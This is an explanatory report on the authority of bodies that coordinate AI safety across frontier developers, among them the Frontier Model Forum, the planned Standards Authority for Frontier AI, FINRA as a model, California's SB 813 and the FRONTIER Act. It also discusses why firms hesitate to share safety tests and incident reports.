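# Bodies that coordinate safety across AI firms: what authority they have over the firms' internal safety work

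## What these bodies are and what they cannot control in an AI firm

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. They are usually called frontier developers. Each runs its own safety tests and writes its own rules for acting on the results. Since 2023, coordinating bodies have formed around these firms. A coordinating body sets or supports common safety practice across several AI firms without running any of them. The companies founded some of these bodies, and governments run others as testing offices. Several legislators now want regulators with legal powers over the whole industry.

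A coordinating body lacks operational control, the power to decide what a firm trains, tests, releases or stops. The firm's own management holds that power. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model over safety concerns and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an aggregator relaying a report in Ars Technica. A coordinating body can argue for such a delay or supply evidence for it, but in most cases it cannot order one.

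### One release decision

Suppose a firm has finished training a model and plans to release it in three weeks. In testing, the model broke into a simulated company network more often than its predecessor did. That result alone doesn't establish how dangerous the model is. The danger may be smaller than it looks because the simulated network is easier to attack than a defended one, or it may be larger because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.

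The firm's safety team encounters the problem first. It runs evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It then compares the results with the firm's safety framework, its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A framework might, for instance, allow only vetted customers to use a model that can attack well-defended networks. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which Mondaq summarises as those that materially contribute to death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also describe how it incorporates outside standards and best practices, so a coordinating body's standards can become part of the framework.

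A risk committee of senior staff usually reads the safety team's findings next and makes a recommendation. The team, the committee and the procedures they follow make up the firm's internal safety function, which tests models, judges risk and advises on or decides release. People above the committee usually make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Boards also appoint and dismiss chief executives, so a director's concerns matter even where directors do not vote on releases.

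Anthropic is also overseen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which advises the leadership on major decisions involving AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust has more formal power over Anthropic than any industry association has over a member, but it is not a coordinating body because it oversees only Anthropic.

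An outside body could take part in this decision at several points. It could help write the tests in advance, which would at least let the committee see whether a rival's model produced the same result on the same task. It could also run its own tests on the model. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that firms give new models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). For the firm in the example, a full 30 days would mean either launching later or having an unfinished version tested. An external auditor, an outside organisation that checks whether a firm's controls exist and work, could examine whether the committee followed the framework. A body with access to the chief executive or the directors could raise its concerns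 with them before they decide.

All of these routes depend on what the firm hands over. Unless a contract or a law fixes the terms, its staff choose which version of the model outsiders see, for how long, and with how much documentation. A check tied to public release also comes after the training run, and possibly after the firm's own engineers have begun to work with the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one bill before the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would address this by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. No association of firms has comparable access across its members.

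### Consortium, statutory and governmental bodies

How much a body can influence that release depends first on where its authority comes from. Firms give a body consortium authority by joining it or signing a contract. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has this kind of authority, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would too. Another example is the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that third parties can use to check whether models, infrastructure and applications conform to standards, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

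Statutory authority comes from a law and binds firms whether or not they agree. The example AI executives cite most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body funded by an industry that writes and enforces rules for its members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA's income comes from member fees and that its powers include licensing securities professionals.

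Australia has chosen a more conventional regulator. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country. These would include independent evaluation of models and rapid notification of incidents, with "significant penalties" for breaches. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, start date or thresholds for deciding which firms the duties would cover.

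Governmental testing bodies are public offices with technical staff, and they generally cannot compel AI firms to act. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, includes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the bodies that run evaluations. It says national safety institutes are meant to build governments' own capacity to check the risks of frontier models.

| | Consortium body | Statutory body | Governmental testing body |
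|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | FMF; SAFA (planned) | FINRA (finance); Australia's AI regulator (planned) | CAISI; national AI safety institutes |
| Legal basis | Founding agreement, membership terms, contracts | Legislation | Mandate from a government or department |
| Members | Firms that choose to join | Every firm the law covers | None; firms cooperate, mostly by agreement |
| Funding | Mainly the member firms | Member fees at FINRA; public money or levies elsewhere | Public budget |
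| Powers | Publishes shared practice, funds research, may arrange tests or accredit auditors | Enforces rules and imposes penalties within the law's limits | Tests models, publishes methods, advises ministers and agencies |
| What it cannot do | Bind a firm that stays out; stop a member's release unless the member has agreed to that power | Act beyond the statute; run the firm's research | Demand a model or forbid its release without further legal powers |

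In practice, the boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. Hassabis's proposal, for example, started in the first column and aimed to move to the second. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared it with a plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would start with voluntary cooperation. Both men accepted outside scrutiny but disagreed over whether the government alone should have the final say.

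Hashim and colleagues report that three bills in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block releases, which would take one piece of operational control away from firms. None had become law by early December 2026. In *United States*, a November 2026 overview, the lawyer Tam writes that the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, while states such as California require firms to publish frameworks and report incidents. However, the federal government may be able to do more than its formal powers suggest. Hashim and colleagues think one of the bills, which would require approval before release, in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach.

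At the other extreme, firms can endorse common principles without any body to carry them out. On 4 December 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, under which developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not designed to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In the earlier example of the worrying test result, a safety team could quote such principles to its chief executive, but nobody outside the firm would be responsible for following up.

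### The Frontier Model Forum

The FMF is the oldest body that the leading developers have set up for this purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders limited membership to firms that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. As a result, the FMF is small, and the firms that fund it and sit on its governing board are the same ones whose practice it hopes to improve.

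In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. That month the Forum and several philanthropic donors also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. Since then Meserole and a small staff have led the Forum, which has mainly produced briefs and technical reports that give guidance on what a safety framework should contain or how to test for dangerous capabilities. It also brings the members' specialists together, and in 2025 the members signed an agreement through it to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

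The safety team at the firm with the worrying test result can take a better test method from a Forum report, or learn from colleagues at other firms that they have seen something similar. If the chief executive then releases the model anyway, the Forum has no procedure for stopping the launch and cannot fine the firm. Its only plausible sanction is to withdraw the firm's membership.

Meta's position shows that joining the Forum commits a firm to little. Meta joined in 2024, but by September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was rejecting calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

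### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA is an attempt by three of the Forum's founders to build a body with more control over firms than the Forum has. The idea goes back to the essay Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, which proposed a US-led body that would test the most powerful systems before release and could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The body would cover open and closed models from the United States and abroad, and would test for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity risks and ways around a model's safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, which relays the Financial Times. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the proposal within a week, Fortune (2026) reported.

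The National reports that Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy. The plan's best-known advocate therefore no longer has the job in which he could most directly have bound Google to it.

Little of what followed is on the record. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the remaining detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They first described talks among the three firms in *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 24 September, the outlet's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the firms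 would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the story. It adds, citing the same report, that the firms had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled for lack of support inside the administration.

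The fullest account of the September report is a Chinese article by 李 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to the article, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and specify what the firms' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. It would set up a system for qualifying independent auditors, so that firms could not just choose the most lenient ones. It would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, and that choice would affect competitors.

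A working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Reported candidates for the senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Nobody had formally approached some of the candidates, 李 writes, and it was unclear whether all of them were still being considered. The companies had contacted both Krishnan and Prabhakar, according to ETV Bharat. The names suggest that the firms want someone with standing in both parties, but they are little evidence of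 how independent that person would be.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government office that already performs evaluations. Some members wanted SAFA to add its own evaluations because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. If SAFA only supports other testers, its influence on a release will depend on which testers the firm lets in and what the firm does with their findings. If it runs its own tests, it will need computing power and scarce specialists. Hassabis expected the money for these to come mostly from industry, which would make SAFA financially dependent on the firms whose models it examines.

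SAFA's membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models crossed a capability threshold. It remains unexplained how a consortium could hold a firm to standards it had not accepted. It is also unclear how SAFA would enforce its standards against its own members, since Stan notes that nobody has set out its powers. Without a contractual right to hold back a release or publish an adverse finding, SAFA would be in roughly the same position as the FMF when a chief executive decides to go ahead with a release. 李 cites an unnamed person who had worked with the FMF and doubted that such an organisation would solve the problem at all. This person remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond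 to public worry by founding a new body.

As of early December 2026, SAFA is best described as still in preparation. Reporting that draws on people close to the plan gives only a hoped-for launch window of late 2026 or early 2027, although an aggregator claimed in October that the firms had already launched it. Even if SAFA starts promptly, it will be late for one of its main tasks, qualifying auditors. The six companies that signed the White House accord, a voluntary commitment on internal controls and audits, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the six, so they may well have chosen their auditors before SAFA has qualified any.

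## Where a coordinating body's legal authority comes from

A body such as SAFA can write rules for its members, but a firm has reason to obey them only if disobedience has consequences. Those consequences can come from a public promise, a membership contract, a benefit reserved for participants, official recognition of the body, or a statute that makes membership compulsory. Each successive source on this list makes it harder for a firm to leave and gives it less say over who judges it.

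### Pledges and membership contracts

A public pledge gives a coordinating body almost nothing to enforce. A firm that publicly promises to test its models has not made a contract with anyone, so neither the body nor a rival can normally sue if the firm breaks its promise. The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles both rest on such promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can still act if a promise deceives consumers, and it has pursued companies that broke their published privacy policies. Investors can sue over false statements that cost them money. But both remedies depend on what the firm told people, so a firm can avoid them in future by announcing a weaker policy before acting on it.

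A membership contract lets the body sue a firm that breaks its commitments. Suppose the firm with the worrying test result had agreed to let SAFA test each model for 30 days before release, then launched after ten. If SAFA sued, a US court would probably award money rather than order the firm to withdraw the model, and SAFA would struggle to prove a loss, since an early launch mostly endangers other people. The contract could fix damages in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce an amount set to punish a breach rather than to estimate the harm.

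Associations therefore rely more on their own discipline, such as fines, suspension and expulsion under rules that members accept when they join. Courts usually leave such decisions alone if the association has followed its own procedures, and a member can sue if it hasn't. This discipline works in sports leagues because a club that leaves the league has nobody to play against. Expulsion is less of a threat to an AI developer, which can sell its model without belonging to an association.

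A developer can also resign, normally after a period of notice. For a body like SAFA, a long notice period might be more useful than a schedule of fines, because it would prevent a firm from resigning just before a disputed release.

### Benefits and official recognition

A government can encourage participation without requiring it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a 2015 US law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The law protects only sharing that meets its terms, and a firm that stops sharing gives up only that protection. The benefit also depends on politics. Roll Call reported in June that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped hold up a long-term renewal of the law.

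OpenAI wants something similar for AI safety. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, calls for legal certainty when developers share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, but opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms.

When an agency recognises a private body, it vouches for the body's competence and can later withdraw its approval. The agency's conditions bind the body, but they bind a developer only if another rule requires the developer to use a recognised body or meet its standards. OpenAI proposed both recognition and a requirement of this kind. CAISI would certify outside assessors, and developers above a capability threshold would have to undergo periodic assessments by them. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI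 missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that such an evaluation would bind firms only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. An agency without enough staff would keep missing deadlines while firms kept releasing models. Khan thinks liability for severe harms would have to give the other duties their force, and points out that OpenAI left liability as a single principle for legislators to work out.

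The federal oversight that SAFA's founders first wanted depended on a draft White House executive order, according to Stan. Even a signed order would probably have given SAFA much less power than FINRA has. A president can direct federal agencies to work with a private body, within existing law, but generally can't force companies to join one without an act of Congress.

### How FINRA's authority works

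The three firms reportedly took FINRA as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation whose power begins with a statute. A 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allows an association of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before registering an association, the SEC must find that it can enforce the securities laws against its members, gives them fair representation in choosing its directors, and has fair disciplinary procedures. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when an association of securities dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

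Almost every firm that trades securities with the public must join FINRA. For some years brokers could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead, but Congress ended that option in 1983. A broker can still resign, but it then has to give up most of its business.

FINRA proposes its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. FINRA files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment before approving or rejecting it. Some routine changes take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, a power that is important in the constitutional cases discussed below.

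FINRA's examiners then inspect the firms. Under FINRA Rule 8210, they can demand records and sworn testimony without going to court, and a broker who refuses risks suspension and eventually a permanent bar from the industry. The SEC inspects FINRA and can examine the same brokers directly if it doubts FINRA's work.

When the examiners find a violation, many firms settle. If a firm contests the charge, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty, and then to a federal court of appeals.

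In the mid-2020s FINRA employed around 4,000 people and spent well over $1 billion a year to oversee about 3,300 firms. It reported total fines of close to $90 million in 2023 and about $60 million in 2024, which covered only a small part of its costs. In June 2021 it imposed its largest penalty up to that time, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers. An AI body would have far fewer firms to oversee, though each inspection would probably cost more.

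In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), the federal appeals court in New York held that FINRA could not sue to collect unpaid disciplinary fines. A former broker who doesn't plan to return to the industry can therefore leave a fine unpaid. FINRA's leverage over working brokers comes from its power to exclude them from the industry, which it has because federal law makes membership compulsory.

SAFA would lack nearly all of this if it launched on the terms reported in September.

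| Part of the system | FINRA | SAFA as a purely private body |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to join | Federal statute | None; firms choose |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves, rejects or amends | Whoever the founding firms put in charge |
| Access to records | Members must comply or face suspension | Whatever the contract allows |
| Heaviest sanction | Exclusion from the industry | Loss of membership |
| Appeal | Internal council, then SEC, then federal court | Internal procedure, then an ordinary contract suit |
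| Lawsuits against the body | Courts grant immunity for its regulatory work | No special protection |
| Firms outside it | Few can operate lawfully | Free to operate |

SAFA's members could supply some of the items in the right-hand column by contract, such as by giving SAFA access to their records and agreeing to an independent appeal panel. But they could not agree among themselves to keep an outsider off the market, and a member they expelled could carry on as before. Only a legislature can change that, as Congress did when it replaced the electricity industry's voluntary rules with compulsory ones.

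### The constitutional limit on private regulators

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help administer federal law only if a government agency supervises it and keeps the final decision. If Congress gave FINRA's powers to an AI association, it would have to put the association under an agency in this way. The Supreme Court set this limit in two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let large producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it allowed boards of producers to propose minimum prices because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

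The doctrine does not restrict an association that relies only on contract. SAFA could therefore start without government supervision, and the doctrine would become a problem only if Congress later gave SAFA power over firms that had not agreed.

A dispute over a Utah broker, Alpine Securities, shows how the limit applies to FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion over its fees and its handling of customers' money, and told it to stop the practices in the meantime. FINRA later alleged that Alpine had continued them and opened a fast-track case that could have ended in immediate expulsion, and Alpine sued. On 22 November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The judges reasoned that review after expulsion would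 come too late, because a broker shut out of the industry might no longer exist by the time it won.

The ruling is narrower than FINRA's critics had hoped. The court let the fast-track hearing go ahead and left FINRA's other powers in place. At this preliminary stage, it found only that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA cannot expel a firm before the SEC reviews the decision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

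In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the arrangement down in November 2022 because the FTC could not rewrite the Authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In July 2024 the same court accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but held that the enforcement powers were still unconstitutional, because the Authority could investigate people, search premises and bring charges, while the FTC became involved only at the end, to review the penalty.

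The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the law, reasoning that the FTC could use its new control over the rules to limit how the Authority enforced them. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's 2024 judgment and the Eighth Circuit's judgment, and told both courts to reconsider their cases in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That decision, issued three days earlier, upheld a telephone-subsidy fund that a private corporation helps to run, because the corporation advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions.

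The two vacated judgments no longer bind any court. The Sixth Circuit's judgment still stands because the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2024. Together, the cases suggest that judges are likely to look for an agency that can change the private body's rules and step in before a severe penalty takes effect.

For an AI body, the hard part would be the timing of official review. Suppose Congress let a private authority forbid a model's release, and the authority did so to the firm in the earlier example. The firm would argue that a ban in force before any official had reviewed the evidence harmed it as expulsion would have harmed Alpine. This argument is weaker than Alpine's, because a delay costs a firm sales, while expulsion ends its business. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting the private authority recommend a ban and having an official decide. That official would need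 staff who could assess the evidence within days, so Khan's point about CAISI's capacity would apply too.

### California's SB 813

California has chosen to recognise AI auditors officially. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a second bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organisation (IVO) is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system or model.

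The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedure for suspending an IVO. Grounds for suspension must include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO must also be independent of the firm it assesses in its operations and management.

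That last condition would make it hard for SAFA to qualify as a verifier of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, at least while those firms fund and control it. SAFA could still influence the system through its standards, because the agency must consider existing standards from standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI firms.

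SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. A firm that commissions an audit mainly gains evidence for its defense. If someone later sues over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can weigh it with the other evidence and still find the firm liable. SB 813 does not address firms that skipped the audit, though a plaintiff's lawyer would probably bring up the missing audit.

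Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more. In 2025 the bill was titled "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (Plural Policy, *SB 813*). These organisations would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers a legal presumption in civil cases, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The presumption, which is not in the final law, would have made an injured person's case harder because the court would have started from a position that favoured the developer.

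The enacted law also omits a planned state commission. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the commission as the first provision of the bill's January version and names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. A later California State Assembly analysis describes two sets of standards the commission would have written, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more demanding one for emerging best practice. The enacted law leaves the work to an existing agency and gives firms much less reason to volunteer.

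### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification mandatory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The two first proposed the idea in a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also proposed independent verification organisations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

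Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Every "very large" developer, defined as a firm with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would have to retain one. The IVO would judge whether the firm's safety framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would also assess models that the firm uses only internally.

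In outline, the IVO for the firm with the worrying test result would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the firm at the same time, so the firm could not soften it first. The firm would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the IVO concluded that new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days.

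If the IVO concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it could not stop the release itself but would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed on a fresh finding. A firm that violated either order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. Because officials grant the licences and issue the orders, the bill should be less open to constitutional challenge than an arrangement that gave a private body its own power to punish.

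An IVO would have less influence outside an emergency. A firm that denied access or skipped a required report would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the July text does not directly require the firm to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The firm would have to explain to the government how it responded to them and publish a redacted version of the assessment.

The bill would create another way for industry standards to gain legal force. Large developers would have to comply with their own safety frameworks, which would have to cover how the firm incorporates widely accepted industry methods. If a firm wrote a SAFA testing standard into its framework and then ignored it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, even though SAFA would have no power of its own. SAFA would have trouble becoming an IVO, because the Under Secretary would have to find that it had demonstrated its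 independence from the AI industry.

Under the bill, a licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, while the developer would get no comparable protection. The IVO could still be liable for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but the victim would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The main check on an IVO would therefore be the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

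Fathom, which welcomed the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world results. Competition could also lower standards, because each developer would choose and pay its own IVO and might favour a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but it is strongest after something has gone wrong. Discussing OpenAI's similar proposal, Khan suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private market, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

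The bill would benefit developers in other ways. It would make the Secretary's emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A firm could challenge an order issued outside that procedure in court. The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that this provision targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer would get this relief from state law even if it had not yet hired an IVO.

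Khan warned in June that displacing state laws before a federal system could function would leave a gap, and the July text would create one. Its ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but the duty to publish a federal safety framework would begin a year later. The duty to retain an IVO could begin later still, up to a year after the first licensed IVO had capacity to take a client.

Trahan has since proposed changes that would close much of the gap. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. The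 full revised text had not been published as of 29 November, so the July version remains the only complete one.

That version, like any other pending bill, will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting concessions now.

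## How firms are brought to share safety tests and incident reports

Until a statute requires them to share more, frontier developers exchange safety information mostly by choice. A coordinating body can make sharing easier, but it first has to address each firm's reasons for withholding information.

### What a firm can share

The firm whose model broke into a simulated company network could give other developers the test, its result, a report of anything that went wrong outside the simulation, or access to the model.

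Firms usually lose the least by sharing the test itself. Rivals can run it on their own models, and firms that use the same test can compare results. The firm that shares it gives away some of its staff's work, and takes a security risk if the details reveal which behaviour its monitoring looks for. A widely shared test also becomes less useful over time, because its tasks can end up in training data and later models may score well only because they have seen the answers.

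When a firm shares a safety test result, rivals can learn that models of this kind have begun to acquire a dangerous ability, perhaps months before their own models do. But the result also reveals how capable an unreleased model is, which is commercially useful to rivals. It creates a legal risk too, since an injured person could later cite it as proof that the firm knew of the danger. Some results are also dangerous to disclose because of the information they contain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme for tests of biological capabilities, which sorts findings into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those the firm should keep private.

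An incident report shows others what went wrong in practice and lets those affected check their own systems. Sharing one probably carries more reputational and liability risk than sharing other safety information, because something has already happened and the report may amount to an admission of fault. It may also describe a weakness the firm hasn't yet repaired. Others need the report most in the first hours, before the firm has learned much about what happened.

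Access to a model lets outsiders check a firm's claims about it. The main risks are to trade secrets and security, since a rival can study the model's behaviour or use its answers to train a competing model. Firms sometimes refuse access even to non-commercial testers. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model.

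### Why each firm waits for the others

Suppose four firms each hold test results that the others could use. Each firm gains 2 units from every rival's results and loses 3 by sharing its own, counting money, legal risk and lost advantage. If all four share, each gains 6 and loses 3, for a net gain of 3. A firm that withholds while the other three share keeps the full 6. Withholding leaves a firm 3 units better off whatever the others do, so all four withhold and end up with 0.

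A coordinating body can reduce the incentive to withhold results by passing them only to firms that share their own. A firm that withholds then nets 0 instead of 6, and it does better to share if it sees three others sharing.

| Firms sharing | Each sharer nets | Each withholder nets if everyone receives the results | Each withholder nets if only sharers receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
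| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | – | – |

The members-only rule still doesn't get sharing started. A firm that shares alone loses 3, and two firms that share only with each other lose 1 each. With these numbers, someone has to bring in at least three firms at once. A conditional agreement can do this. Like many treaties, it takes effect only after a set number of firms have signed, so no firm risks going first.

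Confidentiality terms and legal protection could also help by lowering the cost of sharing. If they cut it from 3 to 1.5, two firms that exchanged results would each gain 0.5 and could start without waiting for the others.

Real firms differ more than these four do. A leader with much better tests than its rivals might gain only 0.5 from each rival's results. It would then lose 3 by sharing and gain only 1.5, so it would stay out, even though the others probably want its results most. The remaining three would each still gain 1 overall, but if one more left, the last two would lose more than they gained by sharing.

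The numbers also hold only if the coordinating body can recognise a token contribution. Otherwise, a member could hand over old or trivial results, lose almost nothing, and still receive everyone else's. Excluding firms that don't share can endanger the public, because an excluded firm that never hears of a dangerous flaw may release a model that has it.

A government can get firms to start sharing safety tests and incident reports at the same time, by law or by pressure. The White House has so far left this to the companies. 李 writes that it told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

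### The Forum's agreement of 2025

The Frontier Model Forum has come closest to getting the leading firms to start sharing at the same time. All six of its members signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, about 20 months after the Forum was founded. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what firms could share and set up legal protections.

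The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, such as ways around their safeguards, and threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it. It also covers "capabilities of concern", which include helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. The firm in the example could therefore share its result with other members under the agreement.

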